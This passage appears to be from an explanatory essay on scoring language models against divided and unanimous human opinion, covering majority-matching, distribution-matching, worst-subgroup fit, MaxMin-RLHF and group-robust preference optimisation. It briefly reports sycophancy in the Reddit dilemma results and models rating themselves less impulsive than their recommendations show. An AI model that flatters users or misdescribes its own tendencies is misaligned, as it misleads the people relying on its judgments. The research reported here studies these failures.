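$$\mathrm{DA}(s)=\mathbf{1}\big[(h(s)-0.5)(m(s)-0.5)>0\big]$$

The product is positive when both shares are on the same side of 50%, so this is a form of majority-matching. The researchers calculate directional alignment only for scenarios where at least 80% of votes went to one action.

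Where agreement was between 80% and just under 90%, even some of the leading models went against the majority in 15 to 20% of scenarios. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters did much worse, often barely better than chance. The newest models tested include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the stronger models released since then may go against the majority less often.

Some of the misses look like bad advice. A user had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their work schedule or savings. All the annotators preferred waiting, but Grok 4 recommended booking. Other cases are more debatable. Claude Sonnet 4 advised a manager who shared their panicked team's fear of layoffs to admit it, while 90% of annotators preferred that the manager hide it.

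The results were very different where people split about evenly. On average, more than 91% of a model's 20 answers to a question recommended the same action, whereas a model that chose at random would average about 59%. The instruction to recommend one action doesn't explain this consistency, because a model could still vary its choice from one answer to the next.

Different models also tended to choose the same action. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten models from different families, on average at least 83% of the answers agreed, however divided people were. Users who switch to another assistant are therefore unlikely to get a different view. The researchers point out that a model that always takes the same side may push millions of users in one direction, but they don't conclude that an assistant should vary its advice in proportion to public opinion.

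They also used agreement to choose scenarios for comparing models' self-ratings with their recommendations. They kept only scenarios with less than 70% agreement, where a shared norm is less likely to determine the answer. Every model rated itself in the lower half of a seven-point impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

### Reddit dilemmas sorted by agreement

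Russo and colleagues found a similar pattern in longer, real dilemmas. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole" and 51,776 verdicts, about 32 per dilemma. The dilemmas are spread almost evenly across five levels of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%.

The panel of different models had the smallest average gap from the human share of "acceptable" verdicts, at 0.22. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for OpenAI's models. Russo and colleagues had reported the same figures in a 2025 draft, and they stand in the version published in March 2026. (The published version also tests Dynamic Moral Profiling on 300 new dilemmas, where the gap fell from 24 to 11 points.)

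The overall average is hard to interpret without the breakdown by level of human agreement. A model that always gave the majority verdict would do badly on the divided dilemmas, and a coin flip would do badly on the others, but both would have an average gap of about 0.25. The panel's average gap was only 0.03 smaller.

The breakdown also shows that the problem extends beyond the most divided dilemmas. Since the five levels of agreement are about equally common, a gap of 0.30 at one level and 0.22 overall implies an average of about 0.20 at the other four. Russo and colleagues found a good match only where agreement was above 90%.

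All these gaps are for a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, the average gap was 0.29 for the panel and 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet's gap is well above 0.25, so it must often have given the minority verdict.

High agreement among people didn't guarantee a good match. On the original Reddit posts, the models were close to the commenters when more than 90% of commenters sided with the poster, with a KL divergence of 0.12, but the divergence was above 0.35 when more than 90% sided against the poster. Russo and colleagues attribute the difference to sycophancy. When they had GPT-4o-mini retell the dilemmas without Reddit's framing, the divergences were 0.12 and 0.14, respectively.

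For the main results, the models judged these retold versions, while the commenters had judged the original posts. This difference may account for part of the gap. Readers of the two versions gave similar answers to questions about the facts, but the researchers didn't ask them for verdicts.

### Benchmarks that label questions as ambiguous

Measuring agreement takes many votes per question, so some researchers decide in advance which questions are ambiguous. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with MoralChoice, a set of 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios with two actions each.

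For the low-ambiguity set, GPT-4 wrote scenarios with one good action and one that breaks a common moral rule, such as "do not cheat". Three annotators judged whether one action was clearly preferable, and the researchers followed the majority. With only three votes, a scenario that 60% of people find clear-cut would pass about 65% of the time.

In MoralChoice's high-ambiguity set, both actions in each scenario are potentially bad. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, used a language model to generate many more, and removed duplicates and incoherent examples. They didn't measure how people divide on these scenarios. MoralChoice can therefore show that a model has a clear preference in a hard case, but not whether that preference is stronger than the public's.

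Most of the 28 models chose the commonsense action in low-ambiguity scenarios and were uncertain in high-ambiguity ones. Seven models, including GPT-4, usually had a clear preference, equivalent to a split of about 80/20, even in the high-ambiguity scenarios. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to prefer the same actions. For example, all four favoured refusing to help a dying mother end her life.

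Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in six forms to check whether a model only seemed uncertain because its answer depended on the wording. They measured how certain a model was within each form and how much its answers changed between forms. Three small OpenAI models were certain but inconsistent, even in low-ambiguity scenarios.

Irrelevant text can have a similar effect. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* placed short stories before MoralChoice's scenarios. In low-ambiguity scenarios, an unpleasant story made Llama-3.2-3B over 30% less likely on average to follow the moral rule. Much of this drop probably came from adding any story at all, since the largest drop relative to a neutral story was just over 10%.

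*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different score for questions that divide people. Its No-Consensus Benchmark measures how often a model gives a neutral answer, such as "debatable". The benchmark draws on ten datasets, four of which include human votes. From those four, the researchers generally kept questions on which no answer had more than 70% of the votes. From the other six, they chose questions mainly by type, such as unsolved scientific problems or matters of taste.

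The five models tested were generally most neutral when answering a question directly, and took sides more often when they had to judge which of two answers was better. The direct answers were neutral partly because the prompt offered neutrality as an option. In a pilot without that option, GPT-4o often took a side.

Neutrality is a poor substitute for distribution-matching, because a model that always answers "debatable" gets full marks whether people split 50/50 or 70/30 on a question. Neutrality may be a better standard for advice on divisive questions, but not on all of them. For example, Radharapu and colleagues note that drinking laws differ between countries, and that developers may want a model to take a definite position that suits each region.

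### What ten votes can show

STAR's ten votes per scenario give only a rough idea of how many people agree. If 65% of people prefer an action, the chance that at least 8 of 10 annotators choose it is

$$\binom{10}{8}0.65^8\,0.35^2+\binom{10}{9}0.65^9\,0.35+0.65^{10}\approx 0.26$$

About a quarter of such scenarios would therefore count as high-agreement. The table gives the chance for other levels, leaving aside "about the same" votes:

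| True agreement | Chance of at least 8 votes out of 10 for the majority's action |
|---|---|
| 60% | 17% |
| 65% | 26% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 95% | 99% |

The errors go both ways, since about a third of scenarios with exactly 80% agreement would fall short of the threshold.

STAR uses a high threshold partly to protect against such noise. The threshold does help prevent the minority answer from being labeled as the majority one. If true agreement is 65%, the less popular action gets 8 or more votes only about 0.5% of the time. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 15 to 20% of cases that leading models missed.

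But researchers can still overestimate agreement when they use the threshold. If every true share of people favouring an action, from 0 to 100%, were equally common, an action with 8 votes out of 10 would have an expected true share of 75%, and a 62% chance of being below 80%. In one STAR scenario, a colleague was spreading lies about the user, and 80% of annotators favoured an immediate confrontation, but Gemini 3 Flash advised letting it go. That advice may have broken a clear norm, or it may have matched the view of a sizeable minority.

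With 100 annotators, a scenario with 65% agreement would reach the 80% threshold only about once in a thousand times. A scenario with exactly 80% agreement would still fall above or below the threshold about equally often.

### Questions on either side of the threshold

Even with perfect data, a sharp threshold treats nearly identical questions very differently. In the table, the rule scores a question with 80% agreement by majority-matching and one with 79% agreement by one minus the total variation distance.

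| Model's answers | Score at 80% agreement | Score at 79% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Always the majority answer | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| The majority answer 79% of the time | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The majority answer 45% of the time | 0 | 0.66 |
| Never the majority answer | 0 | 0.21 |

A difference of one percentage point in public opinion lowers the score of a model that gives the majority answer 45% of the time by two thirds of a point. If a benchmark has many questions near the threshold $\tau$, a small change in $\tau$ could change the models' ranking.

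Researchers could avoid the jump by blending the two scores. For example, the weight on majority-matching could rise linearly from 0 at 70% agreement to 1 at 90%. The model that gives the majority answer 45% of the time would then score 0.33 at 80% agreement and 0.36 at 79%. Researchers would still have to choose the two thresholds, and neither 70% nor 90% has an obvious justification.

The consensus level also depends on how many options the question has. KorNAT, for example, merges its five-point scale into three options. If 45% of people strongly disagree, 40% disagree and the other three options get 5% each, no option has a majority on the original scale, so the rule would use distribution-matching. After merging, 85% disagree, so the rule would use majority-matching. Merging makes sense if only the direction of people's opinions matters.

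### Whether a proper score makes the rule unnecessary

A proper scoring rule already takes agreement into account. With squared error, a model's penalty beyond the unavoidable minimum is $(q-p)^2$, where $p$ is the share of people who gave the majority answer and $q$ is the model's probability for it:

| Model | Penalty on a 95/5 question | Penalty on a 60/40 question |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority answer | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
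| Never gives the majority answer | 0.9025 | 0.36 |

A proper score gives a tiny penalty for leaving out a 5% minority and the largest penalty in the table for contradicting a 95% majority. The penalty changes gradually between these cases, so researchers don't need to choose a threshold or estimate the consensus level of each question. On these grounds, a proper score works better than the rule, which adds noise and arbitrary choices.

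The best reply is that going against a shared norm and misstating a split are different failures, even when they get the same penalty. If a model gives the majority answer to a 95/5 question only 45% of the time, its probability is 50 points too low. A model that always says yes to a 50/50 question is off by the same amount. But the first model usually contradicts what nearly everybody believes, while the second takes a side in a real dispute. An average of squared errors treats the two the same, whereas directional alignment fails the first model and leaves out the second question.

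A proper score also rewards a model for reproducing annotators' bad answers. If 5% of annotators say, perhaps by mistake, that a driver should accelerate towards a pedestrian, the model with the best expected score would give that answer 5% of the time. The penalty for never giving it is small, but training on this score would still push a model towards occasional terrible advice, whereas training on majority-matching would not.

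I think the reply justifies reporting directional alignment, but not switching between scores. Researchers can apply a proper score to every question and separately count the high-agreement questions on which the model favours the minority answer. The agreement threshold then affects only the count. STAR comes close to this by comparing the model's share with the human share at every level of agreement and reporting directional alignment separately for 80 to 90%, 90 to 100% and unanimous agreement.

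### Why people agree or disagree

People may disagree because a question is vague rather than because their values differ. Suppose a user asks whether to tell their boss about a colleague's mistake, without saying what the mistake was. Annotators who picture a nurse giving the wrong dose say yes, and those who picture a typing error say no. They could split 50/50 even if they would all agree once they knew the facts. A model that gives advice should ask what the mistake was instead of reproducing that split.

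To test whether annotators disagreed because a scenario left out detail, researchers can add the detail and ask new annotators. If agreement rises sharply, the original wording caused much of the disagreement. This matters for STAR because its scenarios are at most four sentences long, and Gemini 3 was instructed to make some of them deliberately ambiguous.

Disagreement that has other causes needs different treatment. The No-Consensus Benchmark includes "Are there parallel universes?", which people disagree about because nobody knows the answer, and a question about whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, which is a matter of taste. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may even disagree about whether a question belongs in such a benchmark, such as the question of whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures.

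High overall agreement can also hide a group that disagrees. Suppose 90% of the public belongs to a group that splits 90/10 on a question, and the other 10% to a group that splits 10/90. Overall agreement is 82%, so the question passes STAR's threshold, and a model that always gives the majority answer gets full marks. Yet nine out of ten members of the smaller group disagree with that answer. A random panel of ten annotators would include nobody from the smaller group about 35% of the time.

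STAR's annotators came mainly from the United States and the United Kingdom. Annotators of different ages, genders and nationalities had similar rates of choosing the action that shows a given trait. For example, annotators from the US and from England both chose the assertive action 49% of the time. These rates are averages over hundreds of scenarios, so two groups could have the same rate and still disagree about many individual scenarios. Ten votes per scenario are too few to show whether they do.

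## Fit to the whole population and fit to the worst-served group

A model that matches the public's answers overall can still be far from the answers of some group within the public. To detect this, researchers can measure worst-subgroup fit, which is how closely the model matches the group it fits least well. The answer that scores best on this measure may differ from the one that best matches the public as a whole.

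### How errors cancel

Divide the public into groups so that every person belongs to exactly one. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the public, the public's answer distribution is a weighted average of the groups' distributions:

$$P_H(y\mid x)=\sum_g w_g\,P_H(y\mid x,g)$$

Wu and Bodhwani point out that this formula fails when groups overlap. A 70-year-old Catholic belongs to an age group and a religious group, so a sum over both age groups and religious groups would count that person twice. If a survey records several attributes, the formula works for one attribute at a time or for combinations of attributes.

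Now suppose that a model gives a separate answer for each group. On a yes-or-no question, let $e_g$ be the model's share of yes for group $g$ minus the group's real share. The model's error on the whole public is

$$\Big|\sum_g w_g\,e_g\Big|$$

Errors in opposite directions offset each other in this sum. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical example, the population consists of two equally large groups, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. The model reverses the two figures, so its errors are −0.6 and 0.6. Its total variation distance is 0.6 for each group but 0, a perfect match, for the whole population.

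### The limit on an unsteered model

Suppose that shares $a$ and $b$ of two groups answer yes, with $a>b$, and that the model says yes with probability $m$ whoever is asking. By the inequality behind the case for steerability, its two errors add up to at least $a-b$. The larger error is at least as large as their average, so

$$\max\big(|m-a|,\,|m-b|\big)\ge\frac{a-b}{2}$$

The worst-served group's error is therefore at least half the gap, and exactly half only when $m$ lies midway between $a$ and $b$. A more capable model can't get below this bound unless it gives the groups different answers, as a steered model does.

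For more groups or options, the same argument shows that the largest error is at least half the distance between the two groups furthest apart. The lowest achievable value can be above this bound. If each of three groups unanimously chooses a different option, the bound is 0.5, but the best a model can do is to give each option a probability of one third, which leaves it 0.67 away from every group.

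The conflict with population fit is greatest when the groups differ in size. Suppose one group makes up 90% of the public and the other 10%, and the shares answering yes are 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The share of the whole public answering yes is then $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$.

| Model's probability of yes | Error for the 90% group | Error for the 10% group | Error for the whole public |
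|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Moving from 0.74 to 0.50 cuts the smaller group's error by 0.24 and raises the larger group's by the same amount, although the larger group has nine times as many people. The best answer for the worst-served group doesn't depend on group size, so it would still be 0.50 if the smaller group were 1% of the public.

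An answer of 0.50 is also a flat guess, so a good worst-group score can be as uninformative as a good population score.

Minimizing the average absolute error across the two groups doesn't single out a compromise. If each group counts in proportion to its size, the best answer is 0.80, and the smaller group has no effect on it. If the groups count equally, every answer from 0.20 to 0.80 has the same average error of 0.30. Minimizing the average squared error does give a compromise, which is 0.74 with population weights and 0.50 with equal weights.

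When a benchmark has many questions, the worst-group error also depends on whether researchers average over questions before or after picking the worst-served group. Suppose a model's error on the first question is 0.6 for group A and 0 for group B, and the reverse on the second. Averaging over questions first gives both groups an error of 0.3, so the worst-group error is 0.3. Picking the worst-served group on each question first gives 0.6. Averaging first is better for finding a group that the model repeatedly serves badly.

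### Groups that models match poorly

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models on OpinionQA and found that all of them scored low on matching the opinions of people aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. These models are now at least three years old.

Santurkar and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's tuned models match older people poorly because, by OpenAI's account, almost none of the workers who rated answers to train them were 65 or over. Widowed people and frequent worshippers may also be hard to recruit through crowdworking companies. But the choice of raters can't be the full explanation, because the base models, which weren't trained on such ratings, matched these groups poorly too. Internet text may also contain too little writing by older people.

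The four groups may not represent four separate problems, because most widowed Americans are over 65 and Mormons attend religious services more often than most people. The best-served group also varied by topic: OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were generally closer to liberals but matched conservatives better on religion. A group's average over all topics can therefore hide a poor fit on one of them.

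Every group was closer to the public than any of the nine models was, so a model that reproduced the public's distribution exactly would have matched even the most unusual group better than any of the nine matched the public. For models this far from the public, getting closer would probably have helped the worst-served group too, so these results don't show that fitting the population harmed the worst-served groups. The conflict in the 90/10 example matters more once a model is already close to the public.

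The more recent *Mind the Gap* used nationally representative surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. GPT-4o-mini had an alignment score of 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%.

The study concludes that models fit worst on religion, but its own breakdown by topic gives a less clear picture:

| Topic of the question | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
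|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Other non-religious topics | 92.8% | 89.5% |
| Demographics, such as age and income | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Religion | 90.2% | 89.9% |

Neither model scores lowest on religion. The overall scores for non-religious questions are also identical to the scores for government and politics, so the headline comparison may leave out the other topics. On religious questions, the Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger measures appear to have changed very little, and for Gemini they changed toward a better fit.

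Smaller open models had much larger errors on religion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Jensen-Shannon measure for Llama-3.2-1B in Taiwan was 0.88 with English prompts and 0.81 with Chinese ones. For Gemma-3-12B in Sri Lanka, switching from English to Sinhala lowered the Jensen-Shannon measure from 0.47 to 0.32, but the Hellinger distance fell only from 0.49 to 0.47. Sinhala is the language of Sri Lanka's majority, and a better fit to the whole country doesn't show whether the fit improved for the Tamil-speaking minority.

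*Mind the Gap* reports survey fit by topic and country but not by religious group. Its results on minorities come from IndiBias, a test in which a model picks the more plausible of two scenarios about Indian religious groups. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, with separate ratings for positive and negative scenarios.

For GPT-4o-mini, the negative rating was higher by 28.9 points for Shia Muslims, 23.3 for Sunni Muslims, 16.8 for Jains and 16.5 for Parsis. The positive rating was higher by 13.0 points for Hindus, but also by 9.3 for Sikhs and 5.0 for Christians, who are minorities in India too. On the usual Elo scale, a 29-point lead means winning about 54% of the time, so even the largest difference is modest. The test measures stereotypes about a group, and a model could describe Shia Muslims fairly while misjudging how they would answer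 a survey.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everybody's ratings, so it learns a weighted average of the groups' preferences. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower bound on how far the resulting model falls short for a group $u$, compared with a model trained only for that group. The bound is proportional to

$$\epsilon_u\,(1-w_u)$$

where $\epsilon_u$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. The guaranteed shortfall is therefore larger for small groups and for groups that differ more from the rest. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward model.

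Their alternative gives each group its own reward model $r_u$ and trains one language model to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The method infers the groups from raters' choices, so it doesn't require group labels in advance. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each reward model on its assigned raters, and repeats the two steps until the groups stop changing. Then, at every step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model towards that group's preferences.

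To test the problem, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences, and trained a single reward model on mixtures of their ratings. The table shows how often the reward model ranked two responses in the order that each group preferred. The last column, calculated from the others, is an average weighted by group size.

| Ratio of majority to minority raters | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy weighted by group size |
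|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.689 |

At 10:1, the reward model's accuracy for the minority is below chance, yet its weighted accuracy across the population is slightly higher than at 1:1, so the population score alone doesn't show the failure.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained versions of Tulu2-7B, an open model, and had GPT-4 compare their responses with the original model's. When GPT-4 judged by the minority's preferences, the MaxMin versions won 56 to 60% of comparisons across three pairs of groups, while versions trained with a single reward model at 10:1 won 45 to 46%. When it judged by the majority's preferences, the MaxMin versions won 54.5 to 57.8%, at most about one percentage point less than the best version trained with a single reward model.

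The majority therefore seems to have lost almost nothing, but the test used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about 14 points. Both groups could also gain at once because the comparison was with the original model, and training may have improved the responses in ways that both groups liked. Both groups could also be satisfied in an earlier experiment with GPT-2, where 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, because a review can be both positive and short. No single answer can satisfy both groups when they disagree on a yes-or-no question.

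The objective also compares reward levels between groups, but the raters' choices don't determine those levels. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards fits that group's choices equally well. For the groups with yes shares of 0.8 and 0.2, ignoring the penalty term, the best probability of yes is 0.50 if each group's two rewards average zero. It falls to 0.14 if we then add 1 to both of the first group's rewards. Developers must therefore choose a zero point for each group, and that choice can determine which group counts as worst off.

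### Group-robust preference optimisation

The method that Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) present in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* avoids the problem of zero points by comparing training losses instead of rewards. If $L(\pi;D_g)$ is the DPO loss on group $g$'s preference data, the objective is

$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ L(\pi;D_g)$$

The abbreviation GRPO also refers to the unrelated form of reinforcement learning in the previous sections. During training, each group's weight grows with its losses so far, and groups with larger weights have more influence on the next update. Weighting groups by the inverse of their size is simpler, but it corrects only for scarce data. In simulations with groups of equal size, size weighting changed nothing, while the group-robust method lowered the worst group's loss by giving more weight to the group that was harder to learn.

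Ramesh and colleagues also tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Google's small Gemma-2B model and IPO, a loss related to DPO. Two countries, apparently Egypt and Japan, started with the lowest accuracy, even though Japan had the most data. The method raised their weights and lowered the others'. Compared with ordinary IPO, it reduced the worst group's loss, improved its accuracy and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups.

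This is evidence about steered answers, since the prompts included the country, but also about majority-matching. Ramesh and colleagues describe the goal as matching each country's full distribution, but their training data always treated the most popular option as the winner and a randomly chosen other option as the loser, so an option with 35% support could never win against one with 40%.

They warn that focusing on the worst-served group can reduce average performance, and they report little advantage from doing so when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. Mixing average and worst-group loss can reduce the trade-off, but they don't settle how to choose the proportions.

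Comparing groups' losses creates a different problem when the data include disagreement within groups. The DPO loss is a log score, so a model that matches a group's preferences perfectly still has an expected loss equal to the entropy of those preferences. With natural logarithms, that is 0.69 for a group that splits 50/50 and 0.20 for one that splits 95/5. Training could therefore keep adding weight to the most divided group even after the model has matched it perfectly. Subtracting each group's entropy from its loss would prevent this, but developers would need enough ratings to estimate the entropy.

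Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, pursue a related aim with classifiers. They tell the classifier which group an annotation comes from and add a penalty when the average prediction for a group differs from that group's average label. They tested this on a dataset of chatbot conversations that annotators had rated for safety, with 14 groups defined by attributes such as age and race. The average group AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.66 with majority labels to 0.76, and the overall AUC rose by the same amount. Both could rise because the classifier can predict different labels for different groups, which an unsteered chatbot can't do.

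### Why the lowest score is too low

Every group's score contains random error, so the lowest of many scores tends to be lower than that group's true score. Suppose that a model serves 60 groups equally well, with a true alignment score of 0.85 for each, and that each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.01. The lowest estimate will be about 0.827 on average. With 10 groups it would be about 0.835, so a benchmark with more groups makes the same model look less fair. OpinionQA's groups share respondents, so their errors are less independent and the bias is smaller.

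Researchers can remove this bias by using half of the respondents to find the worst-served group and the other half to estimate its score. But each estimate then comes from half as many people.

Small groups also have a higher noise floor. On an evenly split question, the floor is about 0.08 for a group of 25 and 0.013 for a group of 1,000. Averaging over hundreds of questions makes the score more stable but doesn't remove the floor, because noise raises the distance on every question. A small group can therefore look worst served even when the model matches it as well as any other.

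Combining attributes quickly makes groups small. Four age groups, two sexes, five religions and three political affiliations give 120 combinations, or about eight people each in a survey of 1,000. With eight respondents, the margin of error for an evenly split answer is about 35 percentage points. Parappan and Henao found an extreme case when they sorted annotations by the values behind them. One class held less than 0.1% of the annotations, all with the same label, and they couldn't assess the classifier's calibration for that class.

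Wu and Bodhwani suggest partial pooling for sparse groups, provided that researchers state their assumptions. Partial pooling moves a small group's estimate towards that of a larger population. For example, if 80% of a group's ten respondents say yes and 60% of the public does, giving the public's figure the weight of 30 respondents puts the group's estimate at 65%. This estimate is more stable but closer to the public's answer, so a model that fits only the public will appear to fit the group better. If the group really is unusual, pooling can hide the error that worst-subgroup fit should reveal.

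### How the choice of groups changes the result

Dividing a group into smaller ones cannot improve the model's fit to the worst-served group. The model's distance from the whole group is at most the average of its distances from the parts, and therefore at most its distance from the worst-served part. A researcher who finds no badly served age group may still find that the model fits older women or older immigrants badly.

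In the extreme case, this division makes every person a separate group. Suppose 99 people say yes and one says no. A model that says yes with probability $m$ is $1-m$ away from each of the 99 and $m$ away from the dissenter, so the worst-served person's error is lowest at $m=0.5$. The criterion would require a coin flip on every yes-or-no question with a single dissenter. Worst-subgroup fit makes sense only if someone first decides which groups are large or important enough to count.

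The division into groups affects an equally weighted average in another way. Wu and Bodhwani note that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even if nobody changes their mind. If two groups have yes shares of 0.8 and 0.2, their equally weighted average is 0.50. Splitting the second group into two groups with identical views lowers the average to 0.40.

It also matters whether the groups are defined by the answers themselves. If "people who answered no" counts as a group, a model that usually says yes will always serve it badly. Santurkar and colleagues point out that a closer match to some groups may be undesirable, for example if it means matching racist views. Methods that group raters by their preferences, such as MaxMin-RLHF, avoid choosing demographic attributes, but they could give special protection to a group of raters who prefer abusive responses.

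### Counting people equally or protecting the worst served

If each person counts equally, a group's influence on the target is proportional to its size. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) pursue equal weighting in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They select raters by a lottery similar to those used for citizens' assemblies, with quotas for seven attributes, including age, religion and education, so that a panel of 145 resembles the US adult population. Each panel member counts equally, however many ratings they gave. Models trained on the selected panel's ratings ranked above models trained on the full pool's ratings when judged against principles that a representative US panel had chosen.

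The quotas apply to each attribute separately, so a panel could have the right number of women and the right number of people over 65 without including any women over 65. Even a perfectly representative panel would split 74/26 in the 90/10 example, and a model that matched it would still be 0.54 away from the smaller group.

The argument for accepting this result is that nobody's answer should count for more than anyone else's. At 0.50, the model is further from nine people in ten so that it can be closer to the tenth. It also misdescribes the public by making a question with a clear majority look evenly divided. And because the worst-group criterion ignores size, it would move the model just as far from the majority for a group a hundred times smaller.

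Chakraborty and colleagues base the opposite position on an egalitarian rule from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. Under this rule, a society should maximise the utility of whoever has the least. Applying it to opinions assumes that a poor match makes people worse off, which a survey score alone doesn't establish. If someone over 65 gets good advice from a model whose answers resemble those of younger people, the mismatch may do them little harm.

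The case for protecting the worst-served group is stronger when the same people lose on question after question. If everyone is in the minority on some questions and in the majority on others, the errors tend to even out, and equal weighting treats people similarly over time. The errors don't even out for a small religious group with distinctive views on family, education and medicine. The model's default may be far from its members' views on most of the subjects they care about, while improvements in population fit mainly benefit others.

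Developers don't have to choose one of the two extremes, but the way they combine the measures matters. Suppose they minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{population error}+\lambda\times\text{worst-group error}$$

In the 90/10 example with absolute errors, the best answer is 0.74 for every $\lambda$ below one half and 0.50 for every $\lambda$ above it. Squaring both errors makes the answer change gradually with $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.2$ it is about 0.63, which leaves errors of 0.17 for the larger group, 0.43 for the smaller one and 0.11 for the public. Developers can't calculate the right $\lambda$, because it expresses how much accuracy for the majority they are willing to give up to serve a minority better. If researchers publish each group's fit and number of respondents, readers can at least apply a different weight.

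## Which criterion suits which use

Whether a model should reproduce a 60/40 split in opinion depends on its use. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. On their account, a model that estimates public opinion should reproduce the split, while a tool for public deliberation may be designed to give neglected arguments more prominence.

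### Simulating a survey

Suppose a city wants to predict how residents would answer a draft survey question about closing more streets to cars. It needs to know what percentage would support the closures, because it might go ahead with 70% support but hold back with 52%. Majority-matching gives both predictions the same score, whereas distribution-matching distinguishes them by using a distance such as total variation. For its prediction, the city can use the percentages a model states in its written answer.

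A model can make an important error even when its distance from a group's answers is small. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70, 20 and 10% of a group choose the three options of a question, and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model has left out the answer of one person in ten. The log score would be infinite, so researchers who report it alongside the distance will notice the error.

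If the city wants results by district, it needs a steerable model, and it should check the differences between districts as well as the distance for each district. Suppose 50% of one district and 60% of another support the closures. A model that predicts 55% for both is 5 points off in each district and misses the difference between them. A model that predicts 45% and 65% is also 5 points off in each, but it doubles the difference from 10 points to 20.

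A model that correctly predicts what share of people give each answer may still misstate why they hold their views. A city that also wants simulated residents to explain their answers would have to compare those explanations with ones from real residents.

### Following a user's stated values

Suppose a user asks whether to lend their brother $5,000 and adds that family matters more to them than money. An evaluator should check whether the response ignores this priority or gets its implications wrong.

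Steerability comes closest to fitting a model that has to apply a user's stated priority, but a demographic group's answers are the wrong reference. Knowing that 70% of people in the user's age group would lend the money doesn't help the model apply that priority. If the user is among the other 30%, a model that follows the group will also misjudge what the user would do.

Wu and Bodhwani say that when a prompt names a value, researchers need evidence about that value. They could ask people who hold it whether the response follows from it. They could also send the same request with the priority reversed. The recommendation should change if it depends on the priority, but the facts should stay the same. For example, if the request is about lending money to a brother who has never repaid a loan, both responses should mention that history.

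Matching the majority or the public's distribution may be a useful default when users say nothing about their values. When users do state their values, a model can score worse on either criterion for correctly following an unusual priority. Majority-matching is still a useful safety check on questions where agreement is high, because some people will state values that seem to justify harming others.

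### Recommending one course of action

Most people who ask for advice don't state their values. The worst error in these cases is giving advice that is bad for the person who asked, and none of the three criteria measures this directly. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can fit a population well without responding appropriately to any particular user. Even if 60% of people would lend a brother $5,000, a user who asks whether to do so may need the money for rent. A better test is whether the user, or someone who knows the subject, still thinks the advice was sound after considering the circumstances.

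Majority-matching on high-agreement questions detects bad advice that nearly everybody would reject. When a question splits people 60/40, disagreeing with the majority is only weak evidence that the advice is bad.

Distribution-matching has a more serious problem. A model that matches the split perfectly recommends lending the money 60% of the time, whoever asks. If the model gives one answer with probability $q$, two users who describe the same situation in the same words get opposite advice with probability

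$$2q(1-q)=2\times0.6\times0.4=0.48$$

Nothing about the two users justifies the difference. A user could also ask again until the model gives the answer they were hoping for.

A defender could reply that people already get advice partly by chance, because it depends on which friend they ask, but a friend usually has reasons for the advice and would repeat it the next day. Developers could make the model's advice consistent by fixing its answer for each user, but two users in the same position would still get different advice. The more serious problem is that 60% measures how popular an answer is, not how good it is for the person asking.

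Users' circumstances are a better source of variety. If the model asks about the brother, and recommends lending to a brother who has lost his job but not to one who gambles, its advice could split 60/40 across users without any randomness. A test that repeats one fixed prompt can't detect this variety, because the circumstances never change.

### One answer for millions of people

Consistent advice has a drawback when a single assistant advises very many people. Suppose users would split 50/50 between two actions without advice, and one in five does whatever the assistant recommends. If the assistant always recommends the same action, the split becomes 60/40. If it recommends each action half the time, the split stays at 50/50.

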